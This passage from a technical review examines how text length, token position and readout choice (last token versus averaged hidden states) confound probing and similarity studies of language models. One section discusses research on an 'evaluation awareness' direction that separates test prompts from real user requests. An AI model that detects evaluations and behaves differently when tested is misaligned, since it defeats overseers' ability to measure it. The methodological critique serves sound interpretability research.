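| 16 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
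| 256 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

As texts grow from 8 to 64 tokens, ROUGE-1 falls by 42%, the entity score by 22% and the topic score by 12%. Names are preserved less well in longer texts. In the smaller model, the entity score falls by 43% between 16 and 256 tokens, while ROUGE-1 falls by 35%.

ROUGE-1 is the same at 128 and 256 tokens, but the loss may still be growing, because longer texts share more common words by chance and this raises the score. If "the" makes up one word in sixteen and is scattered at random, two unrelated 16-word texts share about half a "the" on average, which adds 0.03 to ROUGE-1. Two unrelated 256-word texts share about 14, which adds 0.05. Other common words have the same effect. The only control with unrelated passages used texts of at most 16 tokens.

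The falling scores also don't mean that the last token of a long text contains less information in total, because the number of recovered words rises with length. A ROUGE-1 of 0.62 corresponds to about 5 words out of 8, and 0.36 to about 23 out of 64.

Some of the decline may be due to the adapter. It produces one vector per token of the passage, so the 64-token adapter has eight times as many outputs to learn as the 8-token one, from the same number of passages. More training data still helped slightly at 16 tokens. The scores are therefore a lower bound on how much information the last token contains, and they may underestimate it more for long texts than for short ones.

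The more two paired texts differ in length, the more length can confound the comparison. Between 8 and 16 tokens, ROUGE-1 falls by less than 0.02 per added token, so adding a single "not" should hardly affect how much detail survives. A paraphrase that turns 8 tokens into 32 can lose much more, since ROUGE-1 differs by 0.22 between those lengths. Suppose both versions mention a city, and a probe for the city works worse on the paraphrases. A researcher might conclude that rewording weakens the model's representation of the city, when any 32-token text would have shown the same drop. Zhao and colleagues tested separate passages rather than pairs, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

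In one of their examples, the reconstruction got a name wrong even though the passage was only 16 tokens long. The passage was the start of a Wikipedia page listing people called Rob James, including a singer. The reconstruction had the same layout and also included a singer, but the name was Mark Jones. If two texts differ only in a name, their reconstructions might be identical.

### Why one position loses detail

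Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical explanation in *Transformers need glasses!* They compare a sequence of $n$ tokens with a copy that repeats the final token once, and prove that the hidden states of the two final tokens become arbitrarily similar as $n$ grows. Once the difference is smaller than the number format's rounding error, the model can't respond differently to the two sequences. The theorem assumes that positional information fades with distance and that the model stays the same as $n$ grows, which keeps its attention scores bounded.

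The two sequences in the theorem differ by one repeated token, not by an edit in the middle. But the reason behind the result also applies to edits. Attention weights add up to one, and a limited range of scores limits how much weight one token can get. If $R$ is the gap between the highest and the lowest score, the largest possible weight in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$w_{\max} = \frac{e^{R}}{e^{R} + n - 1}$$

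| Gap in scores | 8 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

For any fixed gap, the weight goes to zero as the text gets longer. But with a gap of 10, an attention head can still give nearly all its weight to a single "not" among 256 tokens. The theorem applies in the limit, so it doesn't imply that the last token must lose information about a word in a text of ordinary length, and it can't by itself explain the decline between 8 and 64 tokens. A simpler explanation is that $h$ has a fixed size and that training optimises it for predicting the next token, which rarely requires the exact wording of the preceding text.

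The same paper has a second theorem, on what it calls over-squashing, that bounds how much a small change to one input token can alter the output at the last position. The bound sums over all the routes by which information can travel from that token to the last position, weighting each in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. With two attention layers and four tokens, the first token has four routes, because it can pass through any of the four positions after the first layer, while the fourth token has only one. Edits near the start can therefore have more routes to the last position, though many weak routes may contribute less than one strong one. The theorem treats the attention weights as fixed, but inserting "not" can also change them.

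Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that language models map different inputs to different hidden states. That result is consistent with the first theorem, because two vectors can differ and still be too close for a probe or rounded arithmetic to tell apart.

Ennadir and colleagues derive upper bounds on sensitivity that, for long texts, grow roughly in proportion to $n$ for the last token and to $\sqrt{n}$ for averages. Sensitivity can still fall to zero under these bounds, although their growth seems to suggest the opposite.

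### The last token is also a word or a mark

A last-token readout also depends on which token comes last. "The door is open" and "The door is not open" both end in "open", but the paraphrase "Nobody has closed the door" ends in "door". Its last hidden state starts out as the embedding of "door", and the model uses it to predict what follows "door". Some of the difference between the paraphrase's reading and the other two therefore comes from the final words alone.

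Punctuation can affect last-token readings even more. In Llama 2 7B, the first period in a text is an attention sink, so a single sentence that ends in a period has a sink as its last token. If such a period has a norm of about 930 and an ordinary token a norm of about 20, as estimated earlier, two unrelated sentences both ending in a period would have a last-token cosine above 0.99. If a paraphrase splits one of these sentences in two, its last token is the second period, which is not a sink. Its last-token cosine with the original could then be close to zero, although the meaning is the same.

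In *Mind Your Special Tokens!*, Musacchio, Semeraro and Glavaš (2026) tested embedding models for images and text on the same inputs with different endings. In three existing models that use the last token, removing the final punctuation and line break often lowered accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points on retrieval and on questions about images.

They then trained their own versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different readouts. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with final punctuation and a line break, followed by the accuracy without either:

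| Readout | Training texts | Image questions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Unmodified | 54.2 → 34.7 | 61.2 → 41.1 |
| Last token, after adding an end marker | Unmodified | 55.8 → 50.9 | 61.4 → 58.6 |
| Average, no causal mask | Unmodified | 54.7 → 53.8 | 62.8 → 62.1 |
| Last token | Final line breaks removed | 54.2 → 47.1 | 60.8 → 51.0 |
| Last token | Random endings | 53.0 → 53.2 | 59.9 → 57.3 |
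| Average, causal mask | Final line breaks removed | 45.5 → 41.4 | 58.2 → 57.3 |

Musacchio and colleagues conclude that averaging is robust to formatting and that reading the last token is not. But the version with the most stable averages also had no causal mask, so the comparison changes both the readout and the mask. With the mask in place, averaging was still stable on retrieval but lost about 4 points on image questions, compared with 7 for the last-token readout with the same training texts.

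Training on random endings removed the drop on image questions and most of the drop on retrieval, even without an end marker. Much of the sensitivity therefore seems to have come from training data in which nearly all texts ended the same way. Researchers who compare paired texts mostly use models without this kind of training. The results are a good reason to give both texts the same ending, but they don't show how far a missing period moves the hidden states of an ordinary language model.

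### Last token or average

Which readout works better depends partly on how many tokens carry the property. Suppose negation adds a vector of length 1 to the hidden states of the last $r$ tokens in a text of $n$, and every token also has independent noise of size $\sigma$ along that direction. The last token then has a signal of 1 and noise of $\sigma$. The average has a signal of $r/n$ and noise of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The ratios of signal to noise are

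$$\text{last token: } \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{average: } \frac{r}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging over all $n$ tokens is better than reading the last token if the number of tokens that carry the property, $r$, is greater than $\sqrt{n}$. In a text of 100 tokens, that means at least 11. Under causal masking, no token before the decisive word can carry the property, so the average gets worse as the text gets longer if that word comes at the end, but better if the property is present throughout. In practice, the noise in neighbouring tokens is correlated, which makes averaging less effective than the $\sqrt{n}$ threshold implies.

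Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, provide a comparison that fits this pattern. They computed directions that separate true from false answers and positive from negative reviews, once from last tokens and once from averages. The truthfulness averages covered only the answer, not the question, and all averages left out special tokens, so a start marker couldn't distort them. The table gives the AUROC on new texts and the change from using averages:

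| Property | Model | Last token | Average minus last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | +0.009 |

Whether an answer is true may depend on its last word, while a review expresses its sentiment throughout. Sadeghi and Becker suggest the same explanation for the sentiment results. After correcting for 18 comparisons, averaging over tokens was significantly worse than using the last token for truthfulness in Llama and Gemma, and it was not significantly better anywhere. However, only 6 of the 18 comparisons were between an average and the last token. The others tested variants that keep the highest score among all tokens. Without the correction,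 averaging would be significantly better for sentiment in Qwen and Gemma.

The differences are also small, and length may have contributed to them. Sadeghi and Becker used at most the first 120 words of each review, which makes the longer reviews similar in length, but they did not limit the answers this way. Repeating the truthfulness comparison on answers with equal token counts would show whether the last token keeps its advantage.

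In the next study, the conclusion depends on the readout. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary requests. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair says that the model is talking to a real user, and the other mentions an AI evaluator. They then used this direction to distinguish real user requests from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. With the last-token readout, all six models reached an AUROC above 0.7 at their best layer.

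In Nemotron 49B, the last token gave an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers but stayed near chance in the middle and late layers, where the average over all tokens gave about 0.3. An AUROC of 0.3 separates the groups as well as 0.7 does, but in reverse, so the test prompts looked more like ordinary requests than the actual ordinary requests did. Heidari and colleagues regard the separation as real and note that its sign depends on the benchmark. They had set the threshold using two other benchmarks, where the groups were in the opposite order. They suggest that Nemotron's training may have spread the signal over many tokens, which could explain why it appeared in the average but not in the last token in those layers.

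Length could also produce this result. If the first token is a sink, its share of the average shrinks as a prompt gets longer, so the score may mostly reflect length. Benchmarks would then fall on opposite sides of the user requests depending on whether their prompts are longer or shorter. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt sources differ in length as well as in topic and style. Leaving out the first token, or comparing prompts of equal length, would test this explanation. Until someone does, the result for averages is weak evidence that Nemotron's middle layers represent being tested.

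Ennadir and colleagues compared readouts more broadly, on images, text and time series, and found that none was best on every task. One would expect this if the number of tokens that carry the relevant information varies from task to task. A researcher who doesn't know where a property is represented can report both readouts, but if they disagree, length may be the reason, because it affects them differently.

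### Common closing phrases

Adding the same words to the end of both texts gives them the same last token. With the phrase "In other words," the door sentences become "The door is open. In other words," and "The door is not open. In other words," and the researcher reads the hidden state at the final comma. Under causal masking, that hidden state can depend on the whole sentence in both versions. The tokens just before the comma are also the same, so local wording no longer contributes to the difference.

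If a researcher adds the same phrase to the end of both texts, the tokenizer must split it identically in each, which the researcher can check by comparing the final tokens. The punctuation before the phrase should also match. In experiments by Musacchio and colleagues, an end marker made the last token identical in all inputs, but removing the punctuation and line break before it still lowered accuracy on image questions by about 5 points.

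Chat templates often end every prompt with the same tokens, which can serve as a closing phrase. Heidari and colleagues read the last token after applying the template. Nemotron's near-chance results show that a common ending doesn't guarantee that the property can be recovered from that token.

The wording of the phrase matters because the hidden state at its end helps predict the next word. Sadeghi and Becker cut reviews to their first 24 words and added "Overall, the experience was", which would normally be followed by a positive or negative word. They used these prompts to test steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states to change the output. A direction between their best probe and the difference of means steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means itself when they computed both from the last tokens of longer reviews without the phrase. When they computed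 both from the shortened reviews with the phrase, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. Either the phrase or the shorter text could be responsible, because they changed both at once.

A closing phrase doesn't remove the difference in length. In the door sentences, the final comma is the ninth token in one version and the tenth in the other, although the positional difference is probably smaller there than between the fourth and fifth tokens. "Open" is five places before the comma in both versions, but "is" is six places before it in the plain sentence and seven in the negated one. An inserted word changes the comma's distance to everything before the insertion but not to anything after it, and rotary encoding makes attention depend on these distances.

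The amount of preceding text also still differs. If attention were spread evenly, each token would receive 1/4 of it in the plain sentence and 1/5 in the negated one, a drop of 20%. With the period and the phrase added, the shares would be 1/9 and 1/10, a drop of 10%. A longer phrase would reduce the gap further, but it would leave less attention for the words the researcher wants to compare. The five added tokens would already receive more than half the attention in the plain sentence.

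## Syntax twins and paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3: aligned final tokens against averages

A researcher can also use the hidden states of a text's last few tokens instead of only one, either averaging them or keeping them in order. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, ICML 2026) compared both methods on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Keeping the states in order gave higher similarity scores for sentences with the same grammatical structure, while averaging them gave higher scores for sentences with the same meaning.

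### How language models wrote the pairs

Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed part-of-speech templates for sentences of six to ten words, then wrote sentences to fit each one. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni dropped templates with fewer than five sentences, which left 2,098 sentences in 96 templates. For each sentence, Gemini or ChatGPT wrote a "syntax twin", a sentence with the same template and an unrelated meaning. The average word overlap between a sentence and its twin is only 0.1.

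ChatGPT also restated each original with a different structure. After removing pairs that shared too many words, the researchers had about 2,000 paraphrases.

| Pair | Original | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax twin | The weary traveler stopped at an inn | A clever fox hid behind a bush |
| Paraphrase | We must carefully observe the rules | The rules must be followed with care |

Twins always have as many words as their originals, but the number of tokens can differ if the tokenizer splits a word in one of them. Paraphrases can differ from their originals in both word count and token count. The paraphrase in the table has an extra word, and the prompt for paraphrases set no limit on length.

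### Joined and averaged states

Let $n$ be the number of tokens in text $x$. The two readouts of its last $N$ tokens are

$$r_{\text{join}}(x) = \big[h_{n-N+1}(x),\,\dots,\,h_n(x)\big], \qquad r_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n-N+1}^{n} h_i(x)$$

Joining the hidden states places them end to end in one vector. A hidden state in DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 entries, so six joined states have 43,008. The average covers only these $N$ tokens, whereas mean pooling covers every token in the text.

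Joined vectors can only be compared if they have the same number of entries, so Acevedo, Laio and Baroni set $N$ to the smallest token count in each dataset, which was 6 for syntax and 3 for meaning. Since the originals have at least six words, the three-token text must be a paraphrase or one of the translations that the study used in a later test.

### Similarity from neighbour ranks

The similarity score doesn't use the distance between a sentence and its partner. It measures whether originals that are close to each other have partners that are also close to each other. Let $r^A_{ij}$ be the rank of original $j$ among the neighbours of original $i$, with 1 for the nearest, and let $r^B_{ij}$ be the same rank among the partners. For $N_s$ pairs,

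$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N_s^2}\Big(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} \;+ \sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\Big)$$

Here is a case with four pairs and single numbers in place of vectors:

| Pair | Original | Partner | Nearest original | Its rank among partners | Nearest partner | Its rank among originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
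| 3 | 5 | 29 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ranks add up to 10, so the similarity is 1 − 10/16, or 0.375. If the two sets were unrelated, the average rank would be 2 and the similarity would be 0. The maximum similarity is $1 - 2/N_s$, which is 0.5 for four pairs and 0.999 for 2,000.

The partners' numbers are about 20 higher than the originals', and this has no effect. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni present this as an advantage over cosine similarity, which a large shared mean can inflate. But they scale every vector to a norm of 1 before measuring distances, and for such vectors

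$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

Ranking neighbours by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine, so adding the same vector to every representation can change the ranks. For example, (1, 0) has a higher cosine with (5, 1) than with (1, 1), but adding (0, 10) to all three vectors reverses that order. Such a shift probably affects the ranks less than the cosines themselves, because the ranks stay the same when it raises all the cosines without changing their order.

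High values on this scale require less agreement than one might expect. Suppose the hidden states only sort the sentences into $k$ equally large groups, each pair's two sentences fall into the same group, and the order within groups is random. The nearest original then has an average rank of $N_s/2k$ among the partners, and the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

Four groups are enough to reach a value of 0.75. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) found in *An approach to identify the most semantically informative deep representations of text* that, in artificial Gaussian data, a score equivalent to a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to about 20% shared features.

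### What the two readouts found

| Pairs | Joined | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax twins | Above 0.7 at every layer | Lower, but above 0.4 at every layer |
| Paraphrases | Low in the early layers, high in the central ones | Same pattern, with higher values |

Randomly matched sentences had a similarity of about 0 at every layer.

The value of $N$ differed between the two datasets, which could affect the comparison. But when Acevedo, Laio and Baroni recalculated the joined similarity of syntax twins from the last three tokens instead of six, the curve was almost identical. The high values for twins therefore don't depend on using more tokens.

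Two smaller models, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, gave very similar results for syntax. Paraphrase similarity also peaked in their inner layers, although in Gemma the peak came much earlier and a deep dip followed. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to DeepSeek-V3. But all three models were tested on the same sentences, so any effect of the pairs' length differences would appear in all three.

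There is more evidence that averaging helps with pairs of the same meaning. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues compared readouts on English sentences and their Italian translations in DeepSeek-V3, using a measure of how many nearest neighbours the two languages share. At its best layer, this share was about 0.1 for the last token, 0.2 for the last 20 tokens joined and 0.4 for the same 20 averaged. (On the joined states, CKA was misleadingly high in the first layers, probably because the vectors had so many dimensions.)

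### Why averaging reverses the result

Take two sentences from the same set, and let $\delta_k$ be the difference between their hidden states at the $k$-th token from the end. If $\bar\delta$ is the average of these differences, then before the vectors are scaled to a norm of 1,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\|\delta_k\|^2 = \|\bar\delta\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\|\delta_k - \bar\delta\|^2$$

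The left side is the squared distance between the joined vectors, divided by $N$. The first term on the right is the squared distance between the averages. The second term, which averaging discards, is how much the difference varies from token to token, and it includes the effect of word order.

The following numbers show how that can change which sentence is the nearest neighbour:

| Sentence | Third-last | Second-last | Last | Average | Joined distance from X | Distance between averages |
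|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | | |
| Y, same pattern | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Z, same values in another order | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.2 | 0 |

Y is closer to X when the states are joined, and Z is closer when they are averaged.

In the study's example, the original ends in "observe the rules" and its paraphrase in "followed with care". If each word is one token, the original's neighbours when the final tokens are joined will tend to be other sentences that end in a verb, a determiner and a noun, such as its syntax twin "We can barely see the stars". The paraphrase's neighbours will tend to end in a verb, a preposition and a noun. These groups differ, so the neighbour ranks agree less. Averaging makes the order of the last three words matter less, and what the sentences are about can count for more.

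Acevedo, Laio and Baroni give the same explanation, but the gain for paraphrases could also come from noise. If all three final tokens contain the meaning of the sentence plus some random variation, averaging cancels part of that variation whether or not order matters. Averaging also reduces noise for syntax twins, yet their similarity falls, which is good evidence that the lost order matters. For paraphrases, losing order and reducing noise both raise the similarity, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

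Averaging doesn't remove order completely, because each hidden state depends on its position and on the words before it. This may be why the averages of syntax twins still have a similarity above 0.4.

Anyone who claims that a model's representations reflect structure more than meaning, or the reverse, therefore needs to specify the readout. In the study, a classifier using joined states identified the template for 85% of sentences. A search using averages found the right paraphrase among its top three candidates, also 85% of the time. Each test used the readout that favours the property it measured, so the equal scores don't show that DeepSeek-V3 represents structure and meaning equally well.

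### What a fixed number of final tokens controls

With a fixed $N$, both texts contribute $N$ hidden states, taken at the same distances from the end. Averaging over the same number of tokens in every text removes both the length effect that Mitra and Kumar derived and the dilution by added words.

The total length can still differ, and with it the position of the tokens and the share of the text that they cover. With one token per word, the last three tokens are:

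| Sentence | Words | Positions read | Share of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original about the rules | 6 | 4–6 | 50% |
| Its paraphrase | 7 | 5–7 | 43% |
| Longest originals | 10 | 8–10 | 30% |

All of these positions are early enough in the text for position to have a noticeable effect. Content before the window can influence the result only if attention carries it forward. The word "rules" comes last in the original but second in the paraphrase, so the comparison includes its hidden state only from the original.

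Counting from the end also misaligns the tokens before an inserted word. The last three words of the door sentences are "door is open" and "is not open", so only "open" lines up with its counterpart.

When $N$ equals the number of tokens in the shortest sentence, the window for that sentence includes its first token, which may be an attention sink if no start marker precedes it. The researchers cut off the most extreme 5% of values at each end, which limits massive activations, but the first token can still have an unusual direction.

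#### Equal lengths can raise the similarity

A length difference distorts a difference-of-means direction most when one version is always longer, but it distorts neighbour ranks most when it varies from pair to pair. If every partner is one token longer than its original, the partners' representations all shift in roughly the same way and stay close to the same neighbours, so the ranks should hardly change. If some partners are longer and others shorter, their representations shift relative to each other and the ranks agree less.

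*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) includes a test that fits this reasoning. It compares active and passive versions of sentences such as "The waiter that was humiliated by Bill was snickering" using the information imbalance, which is one direction of the neighbour-rank comparison. An imbalance of 0 means that neighbours in one set are also neighbours in the other, and 1 means that the sets are unrelated. The imbalance was close to 0 for the active and passive versions and around 1 for unrelated sentences. A passive clause normally has two more words than the active one, "was" and "by", so a regular difference in length evidently didn't prevent a nearly perfect score. Loose paraphrases differ less regularly and could score worse for that reason, even if the model represented their meanings equally well.

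Syntax twins have the opposite problem, because each twin has exactly as many words as its original. The originals range from six to ten words. If hidden states reflected only the number of words, originals of the same length would be close to each other, and so would their twins. With five equally common lengths, the formula for groups gives a similarity of 0.8. If the lengths have shares of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, it gives 0.74. Sentence length could therefore produce a similarity above 0.7 even if the hidden states didn't represent syntax.

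Length is unlikely to explain the whole result. The average of the last six tokens should retain most of the effect of position, since all six are later in a longer sentence. But averaging lowered the similarity, so something that depends on token order must also contribute. The random pairs don't measure the contribution of length, because shuffling all partners breaks the match in length along with the match in structure. Shuffling the twins only among sentences with the same token count would measure it, since any remaining similarity would come from length rather than from the template.

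Acevedo, Laio and Baroni report how many words the original sentences have but give no token counts for the paraphrases, so it is unclear how often the two versions differ in length, or by how much. They do name the short sentences as a limitation and want to study how length affects both readouts.

### Removing structure or meaning from the vectors

The study also tried to separate structure from meaning by subtraction. For each original, the researchers averaged the vectors of all twins with the same template, which gave a syntax centroid $s$. They also averaged six translations of the original to get a semantic centroid. They then removed the part of the original's vector $x$ that lies along a centroid:

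$$x - \frac{x \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

Removing the syntax centroid made syntax twins much less similar, while removing the semantic centroid had little effect on them. Removing the semantic centroid made paraphrases less similar, and removing the syntax centroid did so to a smaller extent. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni infer that structure is relatively independent of meaning, while meaning depends more on structure.

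The readout could be responsible for this asymmetry, because they tested the effect of meaning on syntax twins with joined states and the effect of structure on paraphrases with averages. The paraphrase search doesn't support the asymmetry either. It also used averages, and removing the syntax centroid *improved* the share of correct paraphrases among the top three:

| Model | Nothing removed | Syntax centroid removed | Semantic centroid removed |
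|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

Removing the syntax centroid may also remove an effect of length. All sentences with the same template have the same number of words, so their average representation includes any effects of position and length. As a control, the researchers removed the centroid of a randomly chosen template, which usually had a smaller effect. But a random template often has a different number of words, so this control doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of length. Centroids from other templates with the same number of words would be a better comparison.

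### How many final tokens to read

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues had already studied how the choice of $N$ affects the result, using longer texts from books. They joined the last $N$ tokens of English sentences and of their Spanish translations, after dropping the final two tokens because these were nearly always punctuation. For English sentences of 40 to 50 tokens, the information imbalance in DeepSeek-V3 was lowest at about 20 tokens and rose beyond that. For sentences of 100 to 200 tokens, it fell to about 0.05 at around 50 tokens and stayed there. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, with higher imbalances.

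The steep improvement over the first tokens shows that the last token doesn't contain everything the two versions have in common. The later rise for shorter sentences is harder to interpret. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues suggest that tokens near the start contain little about the meaning of the whole sentence, because causal masking prevents them from using later tokens. This is plausible, but differences in length could have the same effect in two ways.

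First, a fixed $N$ covers different fractions of the two versions. The Spanish translations had up to 80 tokens. If an English sentence has 45 tokens and its translation has 60, the last 20 tokens cover 44% of the English and 33% of the Spanish. The last 35 cover 78% and 58%, so more of the English content has no counterpart in the Spanish window.

The other possible explanation for the imbalance is token position. With the final two tokens removed, a window of 20 tokens in the shorter English sentences starts between positions 19 and 29, where position has little effect. A window of 35 starts between positions 4 and 14, so sentences of slightly different length can differ noticeably in their positional components. In the longer sentences, a window of 50 starts no earlier than position 49, which would explain why the imbalance didn't rise again.

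Repeating the test on sentence pairs with equal token counts would remove both effects of length. If the imbalance still rose beyond 20 tokens, the early tokens' lack of context would be the more likely cause.

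## Reasoning and factual-recall prompts before and after length matching

A researcher can select texts so that the compared groups have similar token counts, instead of correcting hidden states for length. Shaheen Nabi did this in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, a single-author preprint from August 2026. The experiment ran maths problems and trivia questions through Qwen3 0.6B, a small model with 28 layers. Matching removed most of the difference in length, but the words in a prompt still nearly determined which group it belonged to. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the direction separating the groups encodes reasoning.

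The maths problems and trivia questions are unrelated prompts, not edited versions of each other, so the two groups differ in topic, wording and source as well as length. But Nabi computes a difference-of-means direction from last tokens, so a constant length gap contributes to that direction just as it would with paired texts. The same methods of controlling for length also apply to pairs, where the vocabulary problem should be smaller.

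### The original reasoning direction

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed the direction that Nabi examines and computed it in the same way, from reasoning and memory questions. The reasoning group contained GSM8K (grade-school word problems), its multilingual version, and the questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro that GPT-4o rated above 0.5 for reasoning. The memory group contained the other MMLU-Pro questions, Chinese humanities exams, and PopQA (short factual questions).

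They mention no control for length when describing the datasets and the direction's robustness. They argue that the direction isn't superficial because it separates the groups across question formats, subjects and languages. Length could also separate the groups if the reasoning questions are longer in most of these comparisons. The results within MMLU-Pro are better evidence, since all its questions have the same multiple-choice format. There, GPT-4o's reasoning score for each question had a rank correlation with the question's position along the direction of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Recalculating these correlations with token count held constant would show how much length contributes to them.

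Hong and colleagues also added the direction to the hidden states while the model answered, which raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%. The direction therefore seems to contain something useful for reasoning, but it may contain other things too, because adding a direction with several components adds all of them.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a direction separating reasoning from recall in reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for exploring in ways that align with the reasoning side. If the direction partly reflects length or vocabulary, the reward may reflect them too.

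### Length alone as a classifier

Nabi first compared PopQA with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, without controlling for length. A classifier given only each prompt's token count reached an accuracy of about 0.965 and an AUROC of 0.994, which means that a random maths problem was longer than a random PopQA question about 99.4% of the time. Since hidden states encode length, a probe could separate these prompts almost perfectly without detecting anything about reasoning. Nabi therefore uses this comparison to diagnose the problem, not as evidence for the direction.

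A length-only baseline requires only the tokenizer, and it indicates how far the groups overlap in length. An AUROC near 1 means that they hardly overlap. A value of 0.5 is less conclusive, because the groups can still differ in spread. In the earlier example, where one group has 10-token texts and the other has an even mix of 5-token and 15-token texts, the AUROC would be 0.5 even though none of the lengths match.

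### Matching in pairs and in bins

Nabi next paired maths problems with PopQA questions of nearly the same token count and discarded the unmatched prompts, which left only 20. A hidden state in this model has 1,024 entries, and in that many dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any 20 points perfectly, whatever their labels. Its accuracy on new prompts would be informative, but 20 prompts are too few to measure it well. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 86%.

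The prompts left after matching are also unusual, because only the shortest maths problems and the longest PopQA questions overlap in length. A very short problem may need less reasoning than a typical one, so strict matching can shrink the difference in reasoning along with the difference in length.

To get more data, Nabi added GSM8K and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. This gave a pool of 160,624 prompts, or 97,477 without duplicates. Nabi then sorted the prompts by length into bins ten tokens wide and took equal numbers of reasoning and recall prompts from each bin, for a total of 200 each.

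Bins can leave a length difference inside each range. Here is an invented example with three prompts per group in each bin:

| Bin | Token counts, reasoning | Token counts, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 31–40 | 36, 38, 40 | 31, 32, 34 |
| 41–50 | 45, 48, 50 | 41, 42, 46 |

Each bin has equal numbers of reasoning and recall prompts, but the reasoning prompts are still 5 tokens longer on average, and length alone separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.72. A remaining difference is likely whenever one group is much longer than the other. Their lengths then overlap only at the short end of the reasoning group, where longer prompts are more common, and the long end of the recall group, where shorter prompts are more common. Narrower bins reduce the difference but leave fewer prompts.

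In Nabi's matched set, length alone still had an AUROC of 0.66. A short calculation shows what this implies. Let $q$ be the chance that a random reasoning prompt and a random recall prompt fall into the same bin, and let $a$ be the AUROC of length for such same-bin pairs. If every bin is balanced, prompts from different bins favour neither group on average, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + q\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

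In the example, $q$ is 1/2 and $a$ is 17/18, which gives 0.72. To reach 0.66, $q$ must be at least 0.33, even if length separates the groups perfectly within every bin. Three equally full bins containing all 400 prompts would give this value of $q$. The matched prompts must therefore cover a narrow range of lengths, unless the bins were not exactly balanced or the classifier used length other than by treating longer prompts as reasoning. The number of prompts in each bin would show which of these explanations is correct.

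The remaining difference in length may not affect the hidden states much. If most matched prompts have more than about 25 tokens, shifting the last token by a few places should change its positional component only slightly.

A more serious problem is that results for the 400 prompts may not hold for typical prompts from the four benchmarks. They make up 0.4% of the deduplicated pool and are probably short word problems and long trivia questions.

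### Vocabulary after matching

These are the results for the 400 matched prompts, all measured on prompts that the classifier had not seen in training:

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.648 | 0.665 |
| Word frequencies | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Difference-of-means direction, best layer | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Full probe, best layer | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Probe trained on random labels | 0.488 | 0.482 |

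The word-frequency classifier uses TF-IDF, a standard way to turn a text into numbers while ignoring word order. In its basic form, word $w$ in text $x$ gets the weight

$$\text{count}(w,x)\cdot\log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $N_w$ is the number that contain $w$. A word that appears in every text gets a weight of zero, and a rare word gets a high one. Word problems are full of quantities and phrases such as "how many", while trivia questions ask "who" or "which", so it's no surprise that this classifier does well.

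After matching on length, length predicted the label poorly, but vocabulary still predicted it very well. A direction that only detected the words of a maths problem would therefore also score almost perfectly. Nabi acknowledges this and describes the direction as separating the studied groups, not as a general axis of reasoning.

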